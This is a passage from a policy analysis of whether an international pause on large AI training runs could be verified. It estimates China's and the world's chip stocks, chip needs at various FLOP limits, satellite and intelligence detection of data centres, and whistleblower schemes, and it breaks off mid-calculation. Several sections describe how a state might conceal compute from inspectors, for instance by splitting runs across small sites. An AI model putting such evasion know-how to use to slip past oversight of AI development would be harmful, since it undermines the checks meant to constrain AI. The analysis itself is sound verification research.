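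The opening count also gets harder with every year of delay. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. With the same share untraced, 11 million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, instead of 4.5 million.

### How much China has

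ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's chips by source. Its figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges, and mostly describe the stock around the end of 2025.

| Source | ChinaTalk's central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
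| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the best documented, because the sellers publish accounts. They include about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, but these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 has unusually fast memory and may be better than an H100 at running finished models. H100-equivalents are therefore a fairer measure of a chip's capacity to train models than of its capacity to run them.

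Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. The analysts assumed that investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent of what smugglers divert, most likely about a quarter, and adjusted for false accusations and for chips that never reached China. This gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by what each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

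Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the reported chips. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not have gone to China.

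Trade statistics still support the general picture. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents produced in China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracing owners estimates that Nvidia officially sold roughly 400,000 more there. Together, these come close to the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China, so the world count seems to leave out the roughly 200,000 made by smaller Chinese companies. All these figures use manufacturers' advertised speeds, which Chinese chips may not reach in practice.

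ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That is hard to reconcile with practitioners telling Graylin that most of the largest Chinese runs take place on Nvidia chips in other countries. But rented chips should be left out of an upper estimate of the number of hidden chips, since they are in somebody else's building and recorded in somebody else's accounts. Adding them to China's stock while also listing them under Oracle would count them twice.

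Excluding rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, or 2 million with Epoch's figure for smuggling. Published estimates of China's share of world computing power seem to disagree because they count different chips. Chinese companies' recorded purchases make up just over 5 per cent of the world total, all the chips inside China make up about 9 per cent, and all the chips Chinese companies can use, including rented ones, make up 14 per cent.

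The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China's AI companies need for the work they do. Running chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other AI services would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Since such chips are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, China would need 431,000 of them, plus 128,000 for training. If those 559,000 make up 20 per cent of all the H100-equivalents China has bought, the total is again 2.8 million.

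The match with the first estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 20 per cent is a guess, and guesses of 10 or 30 per cent would give 5.6 or 1.9 million. The guess also implies that China has more than two million H100-equivalents in transit, idle or in reserve, which is enough to hide a secret programme. The author put surveillance, military-related and industrial uses together at 45,000, but this was his least confident figure, and he noted that military AI leaves almost no public trace. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat public data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower limit for similar reasons.

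China's stock has grown since. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026. At ChinaTalk's average of about 0.37 H100s per Chinese chip, these would add nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents. According to the American think tank IFP, Nvidia had also made about 250,000 H200s, which are as fast as H100s, for Chinese customers by early March, but was waiting for Beijing to approve the imports. By the end of 2026, the stock inside China might be around 3 million H100-equivalents.

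If China had joined a pause and declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the central estimates would suggest that 300,000 to 500,000 were missing. But 1.5 million is well within the ranges above, so the declaration could also be honest. The estimates would justify asking China questions, but they couldn't prove that it was cheating.

### The official 1,882 exaflops

China's industry ministry reported that China's AI computing power had reached 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10^21 operations per second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared this figure with the Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It reported that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of computing power.

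Most of the apparent gap comes from comparing different things. The Top500 measures speed on very precise scientific calculations, while the ministry counted the less precise ones that AI uses, which chips perform much faster. The Star's conversion to the Top500 standard reduces the total to between 120 and 230 exaflops. That is still roughly 400 to 700 times the Top500 figure, but owners enter their machines in the Top500 voluntarily, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best ones. The list was also never meant to cover commercial AI data centres. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch estimates, then it has about 8,000 times as much as its fastest listed supercomputer, El Capitan, and that total includes commercial data centres, such as Google's, that nobody considers a secret reserve.

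If the ministry used the 16-bit format, in which an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, its figure is equal to

1.882 × 10^21 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 1.9 million H100s.

That is almost exactly what outsiders had already counted inside China. The ministry's figure therefore supports the outside estimates and gives no reason to believe in a further reserve thousands of times larger. It doesn't show how much of the known stock the army uses.

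### Known owner, unknown use

Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal what it is doing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a chip under Microsoft even if OpenAI is renting it, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch's best guess is that those two companies and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of those then operating. Epoch began publishing regular estimates of who uses computing power only in September 2026, and these cover just five developers (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)). ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say.

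Counting chips therefore helps Washington much more than it helps Beijing, because a secret American programme could use chips whose owners are already known. Five companies own more than 14 million H100-equivalents, and a government that quietly took over 2 per cent of them would have about 290,000. To rule this out, Chinese inspectors would have to check what the chips were running, either on site or with monitoring devices in or beside them.

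### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Under real conditions, a chip might achieve 40 per cent of its top speed. In 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), one H100 would then perform

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing a treaty's limit by this number gives how many chips a cheat would need. The costs below assume $25,000 per chip, roughly the average price implied by Nvidia's figures for H100s and H200s. They exclude buildings, power and staff.

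| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost of the chips | Share of the chips smuggled into China (Epoch's central estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $7 million | 0.04% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $70 million | 0.4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $700 million | 4% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | $7 billion | 44% |

A cheat could use fewer chips by training in the less precise 8-bit format, which would roughly halve the number needed, or by training for longer. A year-long run would need little more than a quarter as many chips as a 100-day run. But a cheat who had to use Huawei's Ascend 910C would need about 30 per cent more chips, because each is equivalent to about 0.77 of an H100.

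Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. If it did nothing else, it would need almost a year to perform 10^27 FLOP and about nine hours to perform 10^24.

A low threshold forbids more of the models that might turn out to be dangerous, but it is much harder to police. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, could be broken with about 36 ordinary servers, while the count of the world's chips has an error of a million or more. To break a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a Chinese programme would need as much computing power as nearly half of all the chips that smugglers are thought to have brought into the country. Satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so it helps only with larger runs.

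Chip counting can't verify a pause under the strictest proposals, as sceptics say, but there is a good case that it could under the loosest. However, the loosest proposals would let licensed developers train models larger than any that existed in mid-2025, which many supporters of a pause would hardly consider a pause.

Smuggled chips are an obvious source for a hidden Chinese stock, because no seller's records show who has them. But most belong to companies that bought them to make money and would notice if they disappeared. If the state could quietly collect between a tenth and a third of Epoch's figure of 660,000 chips, it would have 66,000 to 220,000. The share it could collect is a judgement. In 100 days, such a stock could perform between 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. An assessor should therefore assume that China could hide enough chips to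 break a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that breaking a limit of 10^27 would be difficult but not impossible.

### How efficiency gains shrink the numbers

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given AI ability by two-thirds every year, the number of chips a secret programme needs to reach that ability will fall at the same rate.

| Ability that takes this much computation today | H100s needed now | In 1 year | In 3 years | In 5 years |
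|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 96 | 11 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 960 | 110 | 12 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 9,600 | 1,100 | 120 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 96,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 |

On these figures, a model that needs a giant data centre today would need only a small one in three years and a large room in five. A treaty could lower its limit each year to keep the same models out of reach, but the limit would soon apply to clusters too small to find by counting chips.

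The threefold figure is based on past progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of this gain appears only in large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly. That would help inspectors, although a run of 10^24 FLOP may already be large enough to get most of the benefit.

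Training efficiency may also be improving faster than it was. METR found that Anthropic's models improved nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, though it did not measure training efficiency. If efficiency gains have sped up as much, the threefold yearly gain would become about ninefold, and five years of progress in the table would take about two and a half.

A pause would probably slow these gains, because fewer people would work on them and the large experiments that confirm new ideas would be illegal. A treaty that also restricted research would slow them more. Chip wear would also help inspectors, since AI chips last perhaps three to six years and a cheat who couldn't buy new ones would gradually run out. But at the historical rate, algorithms would improve faster than chips wore out. At that rate, if half of a hidden stock still worked after five years, that half could do what would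 have taken about 120 times the original stock when the pause began.

### What one training run leaves out

All of these numbers are for a single run that works the first time. A developer also needs computing power to test ideas, prepare data and cover failed runs. DeepSeek's published figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model covers only the final version. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese developers together use about 298 million H100-hours a year for training and research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a small part of this went to the final training of the models it released.

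A secret programme could avoid some of the computation for experiments by copying published methods, and it could run small experiments on a few unmonitored chips. But if experiments took three times as much computation as the final run, a programme planning a final run of 10^25 FLOP would need 11,600 chips for 100 days instead of 2,900, or the same 2,900 for more than a year.

A finished model also needs chips to run. A single copy could answer an official's questions, but a government seeking a decisive advantage might want a hundred thousand copies doing research or attacking computer networks. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100 can produce about 800,000 tokens (short pieces of text) an hour, or 220 a second. If each copy worked at 50 tokens a second, one chip could run four or five copies, and a hundred thousand copies would need about 22,500 chips. The 290 chips that could train a model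 of 10^24 FLOP would run only about 1,300 copies.

Under a low threshold, using a forbidden model could take far more chips than training it, which would give inspectors a larger target. In that case, a government that stole a finished model would avoid the training run but still need most of the chips.

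## Searching for hidden data centres

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. A site with tens of thousands of AI chips therefore needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, usually outdoors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this physical bulk as a main reason to monitor computing power instead of data or algorithms.

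### What gives a data centre away

An analyst studying satellite images looks for three kinds of equipment around a large, flat-roofed building. Cooling units are boxes or towers topped with fans, and they sit on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators are plainer boxes, usually in rows along the building. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, is often an open concrete yard full of transformers and steel frames, though in China it is often indoors. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges and little of this equipment.

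Construction is easier to notice than a finished building, because cleared land and new roofs show up even in free, low-resolution satellite images. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity, enough to power about a million American homes, ranges from one to 3.6 years across the American sites. If a state started building a site that large during a pause, satellites could photograph the work many times. A site finished before the pause would be harder to notice, although archives would still hold images of its construction.

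Heat and electricity use can also reveal a site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and coolers run constantly, and that infrared satellites could look for this. A data centre's electricity use is also unusually steady, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Detecting that pattern requires records from the electricity company.

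### From a first lead to a power estimate

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public survey of AI data centres. Its analysts usually start with a lead from a company announcement, a news story or another database. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large patch of cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because these matched the ones at an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts sometimes find data centres by chance, as when they were looking for one of Meta's in Ohio and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

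The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing, is a good example of what happens next. Epoch already had it in an older database. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites showed roughly when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. A sharper commercial image showed rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the analysts identified as air-cooled chillers. They had worked out from the specifications of hundreds of products how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove, so they could calculate

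power used by the computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies also give off. Multiplying the result by another factor, typically 1.2 to 1.4, gives the site's total power use.

The analysts then compared this with other evidence, including the developer's own figures for power and chips. Their six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW.

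The last step is to turn power into chips. If the whole building uses 1.4 times as much power as its computers, the computers in one Abilene building use about 105 MW. An Nvidia B200 in the type of server installed there uses about 1,200 watts, and Epoch multiplies that by 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment. The building could then hold

105,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 50,000 chips,

or about 125,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days they could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as it took to train Grok 4.

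These estimates are fairly accurate, at least for sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch expects its figure for computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The real errors may be larger, because Epoch tuned its cooling model on some of the same cases it uses to check the model. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell whether a site could break a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but far too rough to show that a state has declared 100,000 chips and installed 110,000.

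The method can also fail badly. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

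Its coverage has grown from about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025 to 44 per cent in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46 per cent in early December. The December figure could plausibly be from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the missing computing power is probably not hidden, because the survey concentrates on the largest sites, and mostly on those that opened in 2024 or later. An earlier catalogue, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), listed more than 500 systems but captured only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of those that existed.

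China is a bigger gap in Epoch's coverage. Only three of the 86 sites it covered in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch's data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. The approach can still work in China when a site isn't hidden. Epoch used satellite images, its cooling model and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 170 MW of computer power, and it expects that figure to double by early 2028.

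### What the pictures leave open

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much satellite images add to what companies disclose. The author is a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch's survey, so the two sources are not fully independent.

One of the two test sites was a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, said in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the previous day confirmed it. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but anyone relying on its press releases would have misjudged the site's progress by months.

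The other site was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacity of one large substation, 150 MW. The author noticed another of about the same size and guessed that it had a similar capacity, which the utility's later statements supported. The images also helped check a legal limit. According to the study, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and by October a satellite image showed 12. This is encouraging for a pause, because outsiders caught a company exceeding a limit and then watched it comply, although they knew where to look and the turbines stood in the open.

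Ordinary satellite images can't show how many chips a building holds, what type they are or whether they are training a model. Images of the foundations taken during construction may reveal where the racks will go, which helps analysts estimate the number of chips but not what they will be used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Analysts can count the fans on a cooling tower but can't tell how fast they turn, and a nearby substation may serve another customer.

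It is also hard to tell whether a finished site is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says thermal images can show when a data centre starts up, but SatVu sells those images. In March 2026 the company launched a satellite that can show details as small as 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful heat patterns to be visible at that scale, but nobody seems to have published an independent test.

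The study's most important doubt is whether hidden sites can be found at all. Even very large data centres may look too ordinary to identify if nobody has said where they are. Recognising a data centre in a picture of Abilene is much easier than finding one somewhere in China, and the author considers automated searching mostly conceptual so far.

Money would not be the main obstacle for a government. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost at least $144 million. That is far more than a research group could afford, but a small expense for an intelligence agency, which also has its own satellites. People or software would then have to examine the images and decide which buildings to look at more closely.

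### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to estimate the size below which each detection method stops working. For satellites, they put it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 MW. They consider sites of at least that size mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and expect the chance of detection to fall sharply for smaller sites.

Cooling equipment could help reveal a large hidden data centre. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks odd. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and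 one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his test sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are very weak evidence. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection rate could drop sharply anywhere in that range or decline gradually. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centres the program found, but not how often it mistook other buildings for data centres, and a search of a whole country would depend heavily on that error rate. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis and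 that a greater effort might find smaller sites.

The limit also applies to power rather than computing, and chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. The Horinger estimates imply that Huawei chips use about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A 10 MW site full of Huawei chips would therefore hold only about 5,000 H100-equivalents. With Nvidia's B200s, which do more computing per watt than H100s, it might hold 15,000. China's dependence on its own chips would therefore make a secret programme easier to detect, but the search gets harder as chips become more efficient.

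Koopmanschap and Barten rate the methods at four sizes, in H100-equivalents, on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What it needs from the other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails | Access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails | Cooperation from its utilities |
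| Documents, informants and other information | Works | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Depends on the source |

These ratings are judgements, and only the one for satellites is backed by a test. Satellites are also the only physical method in the table that a state can use without another state's permission. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from more angles, but a government can refuse them entry, and the governments most likely to hide a large site are also likely to refuse. From 2002, the Open Skies Treaty did let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined.

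Sensors on the ground can detect a data centre's noise, its electromagnetic emissions, or the vibration from its cooling equipment. They have to be close to the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but not for searching a country.

### Too many suspects

A search that finds every secret site is of little use if it also flags hundreds of innocent ones. In 2023 the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70 per cent confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. They thought this range was probably too low, because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies ran for their own use. They estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the size of a site with about 100 H100-equivalents.

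Many other businesses use large, steady amounts of electricity. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the United States alone has millions of commercial customers similar to a 0.1 MW data centre.

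A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 1,000 undeclared sites that steadily use about 10 MW, and that one of them is part of a secret programme. Electricity records correctly flag a secret site 95 per cent of the time but also flag 5 per cent of the innocent ones. They would produce about 50 false alarms, and the chance that any particular flagged site was the secret one would be

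0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 999) ≈ 0.02.

If satellite images were as accurate as the first test and made unrelated mistakes, both tests would flag only two or three innocent sites. The chance that a site flagged by both was the secret one would rise to about 27 per cent, which would justify asking questions but would still be weak grounds for an accusation.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining the two methods, because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still use a suspicious amount of power. But the two methods would make some of the same mistakes. An innocent data centre that stores photographs or runs a bank's software also has cooling equipment and steady electricity use, so both methods would probably flag it. An agreement that required states to declare every large data centre, whatever its purpose, would remove many of these from the list of suspects.

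Secrecy about ownership doesn't narrow the list of suspicious sites much, because companies also hide their ownership for ordinary commercial reasons. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American developers using obscure holding companies to conceal their identities for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. An American assessor who treated a hidden owner in China as a sign of cheating would have to be equally suspicious of American data centres with hidden owners.

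### When a government tries to hide a site

Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be harder if a government deliberately conceals the site, with satellites, aircraft and electricity records working only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and failing at 10,000 and below. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. For anything larger, the main limit they give is the number of untraced chips.

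The effects of concealment are uncertain and poorly studied. A fair test would need a government to hide a site from people who were trying hard to find it. If any government has run such a test, it has not published the results. Concealment also has physical limits. An underground site still has to release its heat somewhere, and a site that takes no power from the grid still needs a power station or fuel.

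Remote detection alone can't verify a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and probably can't verify one of 10^26, because a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed either within 100 days. It has a much better chance of verifying a limit of 10^27, which the same site would need most of a year to reach, unless the government divided the work among several sites.

Dividing a training run among several sites makes each one harder to find, but it also gives inspectors more sites to find. Suppose that they would have a 90 per cent chance of finding one site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and only a 10 per cent chance of finding a site of 5,000. If a government used 20 small sites, and finding each was an independent event, the chance of finding at least one would be

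1 − (1 − 0.10)^20 ≈ 0.88,

which is almost the same. At 5 per cent each it would be 64 per cent, and at 1 per cent only 18. These percentages are invented, and finding the sites would not really be independent, because a disguise that fooled analysts at one site might fool them at all 20. Finding one small site would also expose only a twentieth of the programme, and inspectors might take it for a minor breach. So spreading out does help a cheat, but by how much depends on the chance of finding a small site, which Clymer's four misses barely constrain.

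### What intelligence agencies may see

All these studies use public information. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, and they can combine images with intercepted messages and reports from agents. In 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site. Outside experts concluded that an American spy satellite had taken it and that it showed details about 10 centimetres across, while the best commercial satellites of the time could show details of about 30 centimetres. At 10-centimetre resolution, an analyst could easily count the small fans on an air-cooled chiller, which are barely visible in most commercial images.

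Agencies can probably find smaller sites than the public studies suggest, though outsiders cannot tell how much smaller. Assessors should therefore treat 10,000 H100-equivalents as a cautious estimate of the smallest site that agencies can detect when nobody is hiding it. Sharper images would not solve the problem at 1,000 H100-equivalents, because a data centre of that size can have the same chillers as a hospital.

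Intelligence agencies also keep their best methods secret, which limits how far their findings can support an agreement. The United States might be confident that China had no large hidden site but be unable to show its allies why. China would rely on its own satellites, while most smaller governments would have to trust someone else's findings.

### The complex near Beijing

In January 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a construction site of about 1,500 acres (six square kilometres), some 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. American intelligence believes that the Chinese military is building a wartime command centre there, far larger than the Pentagon, according to *China building huge new wartime military command center in Beijing* (2025), a summary of the story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The images came from Planet Labs, an American company, according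 to Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025). So commercial satellite images could easily show that China was building something enormous.

Its purpose is much less clear. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, the blogger bedwards suggests that the site could hide a huge data centre for developing general AI. bedwards argues that it is big enough, that a command centre would explain the heavy security, and that there are signs of underground construction, which satellites can't see into.

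This is conjecture. Everything it mentions would also fit a command centre, so none of it makes an AI programme much more likely. A command centre would also need computers, cooling and backup power, so finding them there would prove little unless there was far more than a headquarters could use. Even then, the equipment might only be running finished models.

Images can't disprove the conjecture either. An assessor could watch for large new power lines and cooling equipment, and their continued absence would make a data centre of hundreds of megawatts very unlikely. But a smaller one of perhaps 10 or 20 MW could go unnoticed among the ordinary power and cooling needs of such a large complex. Somebody would have to go inside, or hear from a person who had, to rule that out.

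## Watching people, money and communications

Even if a secret data centre were small enough to pass for a hospital, some people would know what it was, and someone would have had to order the work, pay for the equipment and choose the staff. Government agencies already look for this kind of evidence, so Scher and Thiergart expect that governments could use human sources to check an AI agreement within a year.

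### Why research is harder to find than chips

Scher asks how governments could verify a ban on AI research as well as on large training runs. Apart from chips and data centres, AI research needs nothing that takes up noticeable space. Researchers develop many new techniques on small clusters of eight H100s or fewer, and he knows of no method that could find all of them. The results are even easier to hide, because an important idea may fit on a page.

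Research does leave some evidence. Researchers write down their ideas and experiments, so a search may turn up records. A secret team would also need bigger machines to test some of its ideas, and most such machines would be monitored. Scher therefore wants inspectors to review the code of training runs on declared clusters. A useful method in that code that nobody had published would probably have come from forbidden research. These reviews would miss a government that had enough undeclared chips to run its own tests.

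He lists 28 measures, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Secure and anonymous channels for whistleblowers come first, followed by ordinary intelligence gathering. The rest include interviews with researchers and officials, international search warrants, and sting operations in which undercover officers offer researchers illegal work. He also mentions lie detectors, though there is no good evidence that they work for screening. He would use their results only to decide what to investigate further.

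Other measures would monitor researchers at organisations that had declared themselves. Inspectors could oversee software on work computers, check entry records, and require sensitive work to take place in secure offices without personal phones. Some companies already use records like these to catch employees secretly working a second job. These measures would not cover a researcher who had left for an undeclared laboratory, and a repressive government could use the same tools against its critics, as Scher acknowledges.

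He guesses that a ban would cut effort on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law. This reasoning applies less to governments, which can promise not to prosecute their own staff.

### Intercepted messages and hacking

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, doesn't need the other state's consent. An intercepted call could reveal who runs a programme, what they have ordered and when they expect results. Interception is much less likely to reveal a training run directly. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the chips in a training cluster exchange distinctive data only over the site's internal network. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent, and a careful government could eliminate even that.

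Hacking into a laboratory could reveal more, because copied code or activity logs might show what the chips were doing. But hacking is much harder if the laboratory's network has no outside connection. It is also politically risky, because the target can't tell whether the hackers are looking for a forbidden model or trying to steal one, and they might be doing both. A government caught hacking would have to explain itself before anyone discussed what it had found.

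Intelligence agencies guard their interception methods as closely as they guard their satellites. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would rely mainly on its members for intelligence, so it would have to convince their agencies that it can protect those methods.

### Purchases and payments

Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and one such report in the early 2010s helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Customs records could also show that a country was importing far more chips than its declared sites could use. Scher adds that financial records might reveal chip rentals and hiring.

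Tracking purchases works best when money or goods cross a border. A government that bought domestic chips through its own banks would leave little for foreign investigators to find. Purchases therefore reveal more about Russia, and about China while it still wants Nvidia's chips, than about the United States, which can buy what it needs at home.

Larger programmes would also be easier to detect. Buying the $7 billion of chips needed for a 10^27 FLOP training run would involve several suppliers and many officials, but a 10^24 FLOP run would need only $7 million of chips, an ordinary purchase for a large university.

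### Informants and whistleblowers

An insider can reveal a programme's purpose, which is usually the hardest thing to learn from outside. Informants report secretly to a foreign agency, defectors leave the country, and whistleblowers report to an authority or the press. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists many kinds of people who would know something about a hidden cluster, including engineers, the officials who gave the orders, builders, maintenance workers, suppliers of chips and power, and finance staff. Splitting the work among small sites to avoid detection by satellite would generally increase the number of people involved.

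*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) has the best data on why people come forward. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers it studied had a moral motive, and at least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. This is encouraging for a pause, because someone working on a forbidden AI system might well be afraid of it. But half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their own organisation. In a secret state programme, such a report would probably go no further, and the employee might be imprisoned.

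Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to be able to report to inspectors without going through their managers. Under their proposal, a government would regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the other side's inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Each employee would see the parts of the government's declaration that concerned their own work and say whether they were true. This needs the government's cooperation, and it works best if a secret programme uses people from declared laboratories, because staff who worked only on the secret programme would not be sent.

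Informants can also lie, especially if lying could earn them money or a visa. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the American government presented his claims to the United Nations. He admitted in 2011 that he had made them up. Honest mistakes would be much more common than lies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded only 47 people. An international body would need enough staff to sort through the tips, and it should pay only for those it could confirm.

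### How staff numbers affect secrecy

The more people know about a programme, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose that 500 people know, and that each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

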